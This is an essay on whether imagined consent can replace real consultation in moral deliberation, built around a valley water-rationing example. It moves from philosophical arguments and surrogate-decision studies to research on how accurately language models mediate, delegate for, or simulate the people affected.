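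That is right about the two farmers, but the difference need not be small when most of the people affected are in the room. Suppose all 240 households would accept the rule, and the clerk predicts each household's answer with 99 per cent accuracy, and her mistakes are independent. The chance that she gets every household right is only about 9 per cent. Otherwise, she wrongly reports at least one refusal. If 230 households answer for themselves and she imagines only the other ten, her chance of getting those ten right is about 90 per cent. A sensible clerk who predicted two refusals out of 240 would suspect her own mistakes, but then she might also dismiss a real refusal.

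Habermas also does not treat imagined consent as equivalent to real consent. In his 1988 article, he asks whether it is not "obscene" for people who benefit from past injustices to expect the consent of the dead victims. He also criticises Marxists who let a revolutionary avant-garde act as society's proxy without having to answer for what it did. These remarks suggest, though he does not say so there, that people engaged in advocatory discourse may speak for others only when those others cannot speak for themselves, and must answer to them if they turn up. The clerk would break this rule by speaking for the fishing families, who live a mile from her office and can speak for themselves.

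Kitcher could instead reply that people learn to imagine conversations by having them. He wants children to practise making joint decisions at school, partly to prepare them to simulate, as adults, a council they cannot convene. On this view, the clerk's thirty years in the valley are useful because people have talked to her. Those past conversations improve her judgement, but this leaves open whether she needs to hear the households again about this rule.

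Philosophers have given at least four reasons why she should, and they support quite different conclusions.

### People know their own situation best

The simplest reason to hear the fishing families is that they know things about their lives that the clerk does not. This is an evidential argument, so at most it shows that hearing people makes a judgement about a norm more likely to be right. The strength of the argument depends on the facts. If a person or machine could predict the families' answers better than a meeting could reveal them, the argument would be a reason to rely on the prediction instead.

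The most direct evidence on how well people predict one another's choices comes from medicine. When patients are too ill to decide, doctors ask a relative or friend, called a surrogate, what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, combined 16 studies covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would choose in imagined illnesses, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no choice. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than others.

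Perfect accuracy would be too high a standard, because patients also change their minds. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed studies that asked patients the same questions more than once, and found that most patients gave the same answers later. Even so, these surrogates were mostly close relatives predicting choices about life and death. If the clerk were as accurate about the 200 fishing households as the surrogates were about patients, she would be wrong about 64 households.

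Shalowitz and colleagues also found that surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate in predicting the patient's wishes. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested this in a randomised trial with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates, reported in *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication*. Some surrogates read a document in which the patient had set out her wishes, and some also discussed it with her. Neither reading nor discussion made their predictions more accurate, although discussion left some pairs feeling that they understood each other better.

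*Perspective Mistaking* (Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective helps people understand that person. The researchers asked some participants to put themselves in the other person's place before judging, for example, what the person was feeling, whether she was lying, or which activities a spouse would enjoy. Most people expected this to help. It made participants less likely to assume that others shared their views, but it did not make them more accurate, and overall they did slightly worse. The final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with learning it through conversation, and only conversation improved accuracy.

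The two lines of research are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the couples in the final experiment learned fairly simple opinions, while the surrogates had to apply what they had heard to illnesses neither person had experienced. If so, the clerk should ask the fishing families about the dry-year rule itself and about particular droughts, instead of relying on years of friendly talk. Both sets of results count against her proposal to think hard about what she already knows.

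None of these studies tested moral norms. The clerk has to predict whether people could accept a rule after hearing everyone's reasons, which may be easier than predicting their tastes. For example, she can know that the seasonal workers mind being thirsty without interviewing them. Habermas makes a similar concession when he says that in places of extreme poverty and abuse, the bare facts answer moral questions "without further reflection". But predicting what people could accept may also be harder, because she has to predict both what they think now and how the conversation would change it.

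People can be wrong about themselves too. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, had 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people record their moods several times a day for a week. The two groups were about equally happy, although healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse. But the patients also thought they would have been considerably happier if they had never fallen ill, and the healthy group's moods gave little support for that belief. So a fishing family can tell the clerk a good deal about how it lives now, but she should put less trust in its forecast of how it would feel ten years after leaving the river, and might do better to ask families who have already left.

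The workers may also have information the clerk would not think to ask for. Lane's point that people rarely notice a moral problem until somebody tells them applies to the clerk too. The workers she imagines answer her question about the dry-year rule, but real workers might say that the rule hardly matters to them compared with the sheds they sleep in.

### Wants that take shape in conversation

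The argument from knowledge assumes that the families already have views for the clerk to discover, but Habermas's participants may come to see their own needs differently as they talk. Suppose a boat owner goes to the meeting thinking she wants compensation for a smaller catch. A neighbour describes selling his boat for a good price and regretting it, and by the end she wants a guaranteed flow in the river, however much money she is offered. If a farmer had spoken before the neighbour and talked about paying for her to train as a mechanic, she might have gone home wanting that.

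On this view, there may be no single fact, before the meeting, about what the boat owner would say after it. If the clerk imagines one version of the meeting and reports the result, she is choosing what the boat owner would say, even if she thinks she is predicting it.

The argument for actual participation succeeds only where equally good conversations could end differently. It isn't enough that people change their minds when they talk, because change can be predictable, as an acorn's growth into an oak is. If conversation always led the boat owner to the same conclusion, someone with enough insight could work it out beforehand. Where the conclusion could vary, actual participation could help determine what is right, a role it otherwise lacks on the constitutive view of ideal conversation.

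Deliberative polls, a kind of minipublic that Fishkin designed, give some idea of how far people's views move. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefings, talk in moderated groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) reports on one that brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. Among the Republicans who attended, the share who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats became less keen on some of their own party's proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour. Views changed much less in a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions without attending.

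A clerk who had only the first questionnaire would have badly misjudged where these people ended up. But the result does not show that talking changed them, because they had also read the briefings and heard the experts. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) tried to separate these influences in an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest. The 12 jurors changed their views more while inspecting the road and hearing witnesses than when they later deliberated together. Goodin had already argued that most deliberation in a large society has to happen in people's heads, with each person imagining the others. One jury of 12 is slight support for that, but it suggests the clerk could learn a lot by walking the river and reading the surveys.

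Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) used a stronger design in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. During a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, half the participants first discussed expanding an airport, while the other half first discussed how towns should share tax revenue. The researchers questioned everyone between the two sessions, so they could compare people who had discussed a topic with people who had only prepared for it. Discussion changed opinions, mainly on revenue sharing, which few people had thought much about. This fits the idea that wants take shape in conversation, but only on matters where people do not already have firm views. The fishing families probably do have firm views about the river, since they have been thinking about it all their lives.

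Researchers need to run similar conversations more than once to find out whether they can end differently. Michael Macy and colleagues (2019) did something like this in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization*. They divided 4,581 Americans among separate online "worlds" and asked for their opinions on unfamiliar issues. In some worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far. Democrats in one world could favour a position that Republicans favoured in another, depending on what the first few people happened to say.

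So there was no single answer to what Democrats would think about these issues after hearing from others. But this does little to support the authority of actual conversation, because the participants were following their party and had heard no reasons. If the valley settles on 12 per cent instead of 14 only because a popular boat owner spoke first, it is hard to see why that makes 12 per cent right. Even when several outcomes are acceptable to everyone, a coin toss could settle the choice. Most people would still prefer to let the households choose, but more because the decision is theirs than because of how their wants develop.

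### Agreements nobody made

Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, and his objection was about who gets to decide. In one of his examples, a man who doesn't know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can take it from him for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to that price on Monday.

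The point holds even if the clerk's imagined families are fully informed, so that none of them is in the position of the owner on Monday. The neighbour who takes a family's boat and leaves a fair price wrongs the family even if it knew the boat's value and would certainly have sold. The family has a right to decide whether to sell, and it has not exercised that right just because the neighbour correctly predicted its decision.

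Hypothetical consent sometimes matters. Surgeons operate on unconscious accident victims partly because the victims would agree if they could. David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains this by distinguishing two things people value in running their own lives. One is having the final say, which only actual consent respects. The other is living by their own deepest commitments, and what they would have agreed to can matter for that. If the clerk's rule fits what the fishing families care about most, they have less reason to find it alien, though they still have not had a say.

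This third argument is therefore about legitimacy. It gives the clerk reason to think that nobody has the right to impose the rule based on her report, but no reason to doubt that the rule is correct. Its standard is also hard to meet, because actual consent from everyone is rare even in a valley of 240 households. Real communities therefore rely on votes and representatives, which also bind people who never agreed.

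The French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which Kitcher called a good start in his interview with Justice Everywhere, had this difficulty on a national scale. The organisers chose 150 people by lot to reflect the make-up of the French population. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the members met over seven weekends to work out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass these on without a filter, but he rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and the government weakened others. In February 2021 the members met again to grade how far the government had taken up their work, and gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

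Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues observed the sessions and conclude in *"Co-construction" in Deliberative Democracy* (2022) that experts and organisers contributed a good deal without taking away the members' freedom to choose, and that the process created consensus among the members. It did not win much support from the wider public, as Dworkin's argument would lead one to expect. The 150 members had heard the evidence and one another, while some 67 million people had not, and being told what a well-informed sample had accepted did not amount to accepting it themselves. No member came from a low-lying island, though French emissions affect people there too.

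The Convention had no control group, so it cannot show whether 150 people imagining the discussion at home would have produced a worse list. It is better evidence about the promises involved in consulting real people. Members who had given up seven weekends thought the president owed them an explanation for each proposal he dropped, whereas no one would owe an explanation to people a clerk had imagined for a report.

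### Owing someone an answer

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall offers a possible explanation in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He considers a man standing on a woman's foot. She could point out that there is pain in the world and that he is well placed to end it, and so could a bystander. Or she could demand that he get off *her* foot, which treats him as accountable to her. Darwall thinks moral obligation involves this second kind of reason, which depends on people's authority to make claims on one another.

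Rainer Forst, a German philosopher who studied under Habermas, bases his theory on a related idea. In *The Right to Justification* (2012), he argues that each person is entitled to reasons for the norms that are supposed to bind her, and that no one affected could reasonably reject reasons of the required kind. He wants political institutions in which people can actually demand such reasons.

Suppose the clerk correctly predicts, in detail, what the boat owner would say about the dry-year rule, and writes a fair reply in her notebook. The boat owner has still not received an answer. If the boat owner learns that the council has adopted the rule and asks why nobody spoke to her, "we knew what you would say" is likely to sound like an insult, and a worse one if it were true. She wanted the people taking her water to face her and explain themselves.

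If the clerk already knows everything the boat owner will say, and the council has already taken it into account, the hearing can't change the result and may seem like just a ceremony. Psychologists have found that people value hearings even so. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had an experimenter set work targets for students. Students who could give their opinion before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but those who could speak only after the experimenter had announced the decision still rated it fairer than those who could not speak at all.

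This shows that people like to have a say, but not that they are owed one. It should also make the fishing families wary, since a council that did not intend to listen could use a hearing to calm them down. On Darwall and Forst's accounts, the council must not only let people talk but also reply to what they said, and be prepared to change its mind if it has no good reply. If the clerk's prediction was perfect, the council will not need to change its mind, but it cannot know that before it has listened.

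This fourth argument establishes a duty to particular people. The duty applies even when the rule is correct, the prediction is accurate and the council has every legal right to decide. The argument is weaker when many people are affected. Giving each of the 240 households ten minutes would take 40 hours, which the valley could manage over a winter, but giving a million people ten minutes each would take 19 years without a break. For large groups, the duty probably has to become a right to complain and receive a reasoned reply, which is close to how Kitcher's inquiries begin. Parties who can never speak can neither be heard nor complain, so whatever the valley owes to trout or to people not yet born must rest on something else.

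### When a meeting is a worse guide

The clerk has good reason to doubt that a real meeting would be an improvement. In her imagined conversation, unlike in real meetings, everybody gets an equal turn and nobody is afraid of the chairman.

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) recorded 94 five-person groups deciding how to divide money between richer and poorer members. Women in the minority typically spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. Under majority rule, this gap closed only when women were numerous, but when the group had to be unanimous, it disappeared even with few women. This is encouraging for a test that requires everyone's acceptance, because a group that needs each member's agreement has a reason to draw out quiet members.

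Speaking does not guarantee influence either. Paul Torrance (1954) gave American bomber crews an arithmetic puzzle about buying and selling a horse. When the pilot had the right answer, his crew adopted it 94 per cent of the time. When the gunner, who ranked lowest, had the right answer, the crew adopted it only 63 per cent of the time, even though every member could have checked it. A seasonal worker arguing with an orchard owner about what is fair cannot prove her answer that way, so her rank could count against her even more.

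Talk can also produce agreement that is worthless as evidence. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie studied 63 people from two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and the other mostly conservative. Small groups, each from a single city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Members of each group also agreed more closely with one another afterwards, even in their private answers. An observer who saw only one city would have thought the participants were converging on the right answer.

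Participants in Fishkin's poll moved the other way, probably because it mixed people of different views and used moderators and balanced briefings. Habermas and Kitcher ask for roughly these conditions, so the Colorado result is more of a warning about ordinary meetings than an objection to their ideal. But the valley may not be able to organise such meetings. If the farm households and the fishing households met separately, each group might well become more stubborn, and what the clerk imagined alone over the winter could be the better guide.

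But she has these problems too. If she grew up thinking of the boat owners as excitable, she will imagine them that way, and giving them equal turns will not help. At a real meeting, a boat owner can at least interrupt. In Eyal, Steffel and Epley's experiments, trying to take someone's perspective occasionally made people more confident without making them more accurate.

Besides holding a meeting or imagining what the families would say, she could visit the households one at a time. A fishing family in debt may speak more freely in its own kitchen than across a table from the farmer who lent it the money, and nobody can talk over a quiet daughter if she is interviewed alone. Private visits would supply most of the information that the argument from knowledge calls for. But they would give people's wants less chance to develop, because the families would not hear one another, so a mixed meeting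 with a good chairman should probably follow. The council could hold part of that meeting in writing or online to reduce the effects of rank, although Julia Hermann, who interviewed Kitcher for Justice Everywhere, wonders whether people can feel the same sympathy for one another when they are not in the same room.

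## How accurately can AI stand in for the people affected?

The clerk who offered to spend a winter imagining the valley's conversation could now give much of the work to a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can write in the voice of a boat owner, an orchard owner or a seasonal worker, and it could produce speeches for all 240 households in a morning.

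The clerk could use the model in three ways. As a mediator, it would read what residents had written and draft statements for them to accept or reject. As a delegate, it would speak for one resident, who could check what it had said in her name and correct any mistakes. Or it could play every party, with nobody in the valley taking part. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) draws roughly the same distinctions and points out that people simulated by a model can't see, approve or correct what it produces. If the clerk simulates a fishing family, the family may never learn that the model "agreed" to the dry-year rule on its behalf.

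### Mediating between real people

The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose five residents use it to discuss the dry-year rule. Each writes a short paragraph giving her opinion and reasons. One language model reads the five paragraphs and drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32. A second model, which the researchers trained on earlier participants' rankings, uses each resident's paragraph to predict how strongly she would agree with each draft. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each resident and combines the five rankings by a standard voting rule.

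The residents then see the leading drafts and rank them themselves. They criticize the winner, the system writes revised versions that take the criticisms into account, and the residents rank those too. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people liked. So even this mediator simulates people, but only to decide which drafts to show them. If it misjudges the boat owner, she can rank its statement last and explain why.

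The 2024 results came from 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that slightly more than 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The result is now fairly old. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) dates the tests to April and May 2023, and current models write much better. Sharoff adds that participants' opinions tended to move towards the majority, but Tessler and colleagues report that the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight. A dissenter's criticism could therefore appear in the final text even though her side had lost support.

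Preferring one draft to another is much weaker than accepting a norm. Everyone in the valley might give the highest rating to "the farms and the river should share a shortage fairly", but the farmers would still want 17 per cent and the fishing families 10.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the participants never talk to one another. Each of them only writes twice and ranks twice, always in private, and the machine does everything in between. He also objects that the design doesn't allow a discussion to end in disagreement. The DeepMind researchers named the machine after Habermas because, as they put it, he proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández thinks they misread Habermas. For Habermas, people who argue must be open to agreement, but in 2022 he called political consensus "unattainable"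 and wanted every decision to stay open to challenge.

The complaint about agreement needs some adjustment for moral questions. Habermas makes a moral norm's validity depend on what everyone could accept, so looking for agreement is not in itself a mistake. But a test of moral norms must be able to reject some of them. A system that always returns the best available compromise will return one for the equal-ration rule and another for a rule that lets the workers go thirsty, and only the participants' reactions can show which of the two they could accept.

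Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but has doubts about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. In Zaghouani's summary, Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views by communicating with one another. Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that high rankings could mean that participants had taken in one another's reasons, or only that the machine had found wording nobody minded. The 2024 experiments cannot distinguish these explanations, though the drop in division suggests that wording alone does not account for the results.

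Later work has also found practical problems. Sharoff describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were judging only the idea, because they saw no AI output. Even so, a mediator that sceptics avoid will leave out some of the affected parties. Tessler and colleagues warn that the machine may also predict preferences less accurately for some people, such as those who do not write in standard English. In the valley, these could easily be the seasonal workers.

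### Delegates that their owners can correct

Low and colleagues describe Habermolt, a public website where AI delegates discuss questions on behalf of their users. A delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It looks through the open discussions as often as she chooses and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. In each one, it writes an opinion in her name and ranks statements that the delegates have proposed. The website then uses all the rankings to pick a winning statement. She can edit the notes, the opinion or the ranking at any time, and the website updates the result. Once a week she gets an email about something her delegate did that another model judged likely to misrepresent her.

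This partly addresses Habermas's worry about people who speak for others without having to answer to them, but only if users check on their delegates. By May 2026 the site had 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions, about 15 for each delegate, and users may not know about most of the discussions their delegates have joined. If the boat owner never corrects her delegate, the reason could be that it represented her perfectly or that she didn't open the email.

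Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were to one another, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745. When delegates first interviewed their users on the topic, the average fell to 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes alone opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Delegates with longer notes about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike.

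Similar opinions could still be accurate if the users agreed. The comparison also rests on only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who make time for an interview may have more distinctive views. But it is very unlikely that 36 people would each have begun with the same four words. This suggests, much as the research on human surrogates did, that a delegate should ask its user about the dry-year rule itself before saying anything about it.

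### Predicting what one person would say

Researchers test how well a model can imitate a particular person by building a "digital twin". They give the model a great deal of information about her, then ask it questions that she has also answered. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main results. A team led by Joon Sung Park interviewed 1,052 people and built a twin of each. The twins matched people's answers 86 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again later. In another project, Twin-2K-500, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions each. Their twins matched their answers to new questions 71.7 per cent of the time, which was 87.7 per cent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. These figures imply that people repeated their own answers about 82 per cent of the time.

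These scores are respectable, and the raw one is slightly above the 68 per cent that relatives achieved when predicting patients' choices, although the questions were very different. But Wang and colleagues found that a twin can score well while capturing little that is specific to its human. When they used the Twin-2K-500 data to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies, the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals departed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some measures but did not reliably fix this problem.

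Suppose 120 of the valley's 200 fishing households would accept a rule and 80 would refuse it. A simulator also reports 120 acceptances and 80 refusals, but assigns them to households at random. Its totals are correct, yet it is right about only 104 households on average, slightly more than the 100 expected from tossing a coin for each household. The council could use this simulator to learn whether anyone would refuse, but not to find out who would refuse or why.

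*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for models that predicted people's scores on five standard personality traits from things those people had written. Many of the models made predictions close to what one would guess about anybody. Such guesses have a low average error because most people score near the middle. One model, GPT-4, did better, but only on some traits.

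Telling a model whom to imitate may not help much either. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals on Psych-201, a large collection of behavioural tasks. In several model families, the training that turns a raw language model into a polite assistant also made it less like people. This is a problem for the clerk, who would most likely be using such an assistant.

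### Neighbours who all give the same answer

A simulation of the whole valley would need to capture how people within each group differ. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent models, including two from the GPT-6 family, can do this. They had the models answer eight policy questions as 640 imaginary Koreans, each with an age, sex, education, region and written life story, and compared the answers with national surveys of real Koreans.

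On average, the share of simulated people choosing a position was about 30 percentage points away from the real share. Adding the life stories to the basic demographic facts made no difference. Where one real group favoured a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51.

The loss of variety was more striking. Pairs of real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices from a list between 4 and 8 per cent of the time, compared with 46 or 47 per cent for pairs of simulated people with the same characteristics. Two hundred simulated fishing families might therefore express only a handful of different opinions.

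Minority views can disappear from simulated responses. When asked how the government should help working parents, 61 per cent of real respondents preferred flexible hours to higher parental-leave payments, compared with 100 per cent of simulated respondents, to the nearest whole number. On housing support, real respondents split 53 to 47 and simulated ones 98 to 2. Someone who read only the simulated answers would conclude that hardly anyone objected to the favoured policies, though roughly 40 per cent or more of real respondents had ranked them second.

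### Do simulated people change their minds as people do?

The ideal conversation test depends on what people would think after hearing one another, so a simulation has to reproduce how discussion changes their views as well as the views they start with. Jang and colleagues put simulated Koreans into groups of six to debate for three rounds. Participants replied to one another's points, and between 35 and 50 per cent of them changed sides. But when the researchers reran the debates with each participant unable to see what the others had said, the groups in five of the six models reached nearly the same positions, so most of the apparent persuasion had little to do with the other speakers.

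The researchers also compared the models with a real event. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing them was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 per cent after they had studied the arguments, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 simulated participants from the records of real survey respondents. Initial support among these participants ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the model. After the simulated debate, a majority favoured stopping construction under all six models, whereas the real panel had recommended finishing the reactors. This happened even though the models could all state the panel's real recommendation when asked directly.

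Jang and colleagues then gave each simulated participant an argument against its current position and varied only the argument's stated source. When participants were told they had made the argument themselves earlier, between 81 and 93 per cent switched sides. Fewer switched when it was attributed to a fellow participant than when no source was given. Habermas wants only the better reason to count, but here the same reason had very different effects depending on its stated source. Real people also listen selectively, but they would presumably notice if someone attributed to them an opinion they had never expressed.

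The models were at a disadvantage because each simulated participant was based on only five facts about a real person, such as age and party, and the debates lacked the expert presentations and moderators of the real session. Simulated participants built from long interviews might do better. Still, the test shows that a simulation can go through all the stages of a deliberative poll and end up on the opposite side from the real participants.

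Wali and Tayyab (*Before You Poll with LLMs*, 2026) used the 2019 American deliberative poll, whose participants had changed their views on immigration considerably. They gave five models the characteristics of real participants and had them answer the same questions before and after reading a balanced briefing. On questions about supporters of the other party, the real voters became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, by 0.50. Simulated voters from three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters, and those from the fifth model hardly changed.

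These models are about a year old or older, and the simulated voters only read, while the real ones spent a long weekend talking. It is harder to explain away the result of a control experiment in which Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. Arguments did not cause the change that followed, in which simulated voters from two of the models became 0.75 points less hostile to their opponents, more than three times the effect of the real event on real people.

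### Groups that agree too easily

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, examined how often simulated groups become unanimous. The study used recorded discussions of a puzzle called the Wason task. Participants see four cards, showing for example two letters and two numbers, and say which ones they must turn over to check a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". Most people get it wrong at first. Shao replayed 100 of these discussions, giving each simulated participant the answer that a real participant had given before the discussion.

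Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51 per cent ended up unanimous. The simulated groups did so 85 per cent of the time with a model in its ordinary chat mode, and 96 per cent when the same model reasoned at length before answering. Including the other groups widens the gap, partly because a fifth of the humans never spoke and kept their old answers, while the simulated participants almost always spoke.

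Their agreement was also a poor sign that they were right. When Shao disguised the puzzle by replacing the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", nearly all the reasoning-mode groups were still unanimous, but 74 per cent of the groups agreed on a wrong answer. Their agreement also depended little on conversation, since 91 per cent of reasoning-mode groups were still unanimous on the original puzzle when Shao hid the participants' messages from one another.

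A logic puzzle is very different from a dispute over water, and in a contrasting test on a subjective task, Shao reports too little convergence, not too much. Flechtner's study is closer to the valley's problem. It compares AI groups with 12 real citizens' assemblies on subjects such as climate policy, health care and bioethics. The study ran 1,980 trials with five AI participants each, using 11 combinations of models. In a third of the trials, the participants answered a survey twice with no discussion in between, to show how much their answers would vary without it.

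The AI discussions were about as good as human ones on the usual measures of good manners and reasoned argument, scoring 2.94 out of 4 against 2.98 in a European deliberative poll. Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people's policy choices fit their reasons. The more two members of an assembly agree about the considerations, such as how much the cost or the wildlife matters, the more similarly they should rank the policies. The index finds the gap between each pair's correlation on considerations and their correlation on policies, and the score is 1 minus twice the average gap. A pair whose views correlate at 0.8 on considerations but only 0.2 on policies has a gap of 0.6 and scores −0.2. If their policy rankings correlated at 0.7, the gap would be 0.1 and the score 0.8. People who disagree completely about what to do can still score well if they disagree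 about the considerations to a similar degree.

Human assemblies raised their score by about 0.10. AI groups given detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised theirs by about 0.03, mainly on practical questions. Their score rose most on a dispute about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on Swiss health-care reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. The AI groups also began with about a third of the assemblies' variety of opinion. The assembly members moved closer together in their views as they talked, while the AI participants moved slightly further apart.

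The lack of variety is less serious than it sounds, because most of these groups consisted of five copies of one model with no instructions to represent anybody. Flechtner therefore ran a smaller trial of 60 discussions, in which each participant received a set of values drawn from the answers of real assembly members. These groups were more varied than the human ones, with a score of 27.7 against 18.8, but discussion still did not make their choices fit their reasons any better. The real members had come closer together on considerations and even more so on policies, whereas the simulated members converged on considerations but did not change their policy rankings. The trial covered only two models and three topics, but it suggests that instructing a model to play different people does not make the conversation between them realistic.

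Flechtner concludes that language models can support human deliberation but that nobody should yet treat them as deliberators themselves. The clerk could be misled partly because the transcript is courteous and well argued. She would throw away one full of insults and contradictions, but this one gives her no reason to suspect that the fishing families would have said something else.

### Who gets a part?

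When an AI model plays all the parties, someone still has to choose which characters to include. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) shows how much may depend on that choice. Six AI characters debated which of four policies a hospital system should use to share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Zohny then replaced two of the six, a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, with a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser, and ran the debate again.

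Both panels voted four to two for the same policy, though the four supporters were not all the same characters. The policy ranked patients by their chances, settled ties by a weighted lottery and ruled out taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. A nurse and a consequentialist stopped supporting such transfers after the legal adviser said no English authority allowed them, and the consequentialist now counted lost public trust among the harms. A virtue ethicist moved from the winning policy to a stricter one. Zohny says in the summary that four continuing characters changed their final positions, but the recorded votes show only three, since the disability-rights advocate voted the same way both times.

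Zohny ran each debate only once, with a setting that makes the model's output vary from run to run, so some of the votes might have changed even with the same cast. The experiment by Jang and colleagues makes this a serious possibility, because its participants changed sides without hearing anyone else. But the voters' explanations did include the new arguments about law and trust. If the cast does influence the votes, leaving the seasonal workers out of a simulated valley would remove their answers and might also change what the simulated farmers say.

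An AI model may overlook many of the people affected unless it is told to list them. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, gave four models 100 everyday moral dilemmas and asked them to think step by step. Depending on the model, 15 to 31 per cent of the answers named at most one person or group with something at stake. When the researchers told the models to list the stakeholders, likely consequences and uncertainties before deciding, that share fell to about 1 per cent or less.

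That remedy is easy and useful, and the clerk should certainly adopt it. It ensures that the answer mentions several parties, but the list may still be incomplete or misrepresent what they want. Cooper and Velásquez also had three simulated stakeholders debate each dilemma and vote on a compromise that a simulated moderator had written to meet their objections. In the first set of dilemmas, 95 per cent of the debates ended in full agreement, and in a second set nobody rejected the compromise. They take this as a sign that participants revise their positions when someone answers their objections. It could equally be that simulated stakeholders agree more readily than real ones would, and the experiment included no real stakeholders to test this.

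### Nineteen who accept and one who objects

Suppose a norm needs the acceptance of 20 parties, and 19 would accept it while one would object. A simulator is always right about parties who would accept, but 40 per cent of the time it predicts that an objector would accept. On average it gets 19.6 of the 20 right, so its accuracy is 98 per cent, higher than that of any of the digital twins. Yet in 40 per cent of cases it will wrongly predict that everyone would accept the norm.

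A simulator that ignored the parties and always answered "accepts" would be 95 per cent accurate in this example, but wrong about unanimity every time. Average accuracy gives each party equal weight, so the 19 correct predictions outweigh the one missed objection, even though a single well-founded objection is enough to defeat a norm in the conversational test.

Average accuracy can even move in the wrong direction. With more objectors, the simulator makes more mistakes, but it becomes less likely to miss all of them, provided that its mistakes are independent:

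| Objectors among the 20 | Average accuracy | False unanimity if mistakes are independent | False unanimity if it misses all objectors or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 96% | 16% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% | 40% |

The last column is more worrying and probably more realistic. One model simulates all the parties, so whatever makes it miss one boat owner's objection is likely to make it miss her neighbour's too. Nearly half of the Korean personas gave the same answers as others like them, which suggests that their answers were not independent. For the same reason, running the simulation ten times with the same model would not help much.

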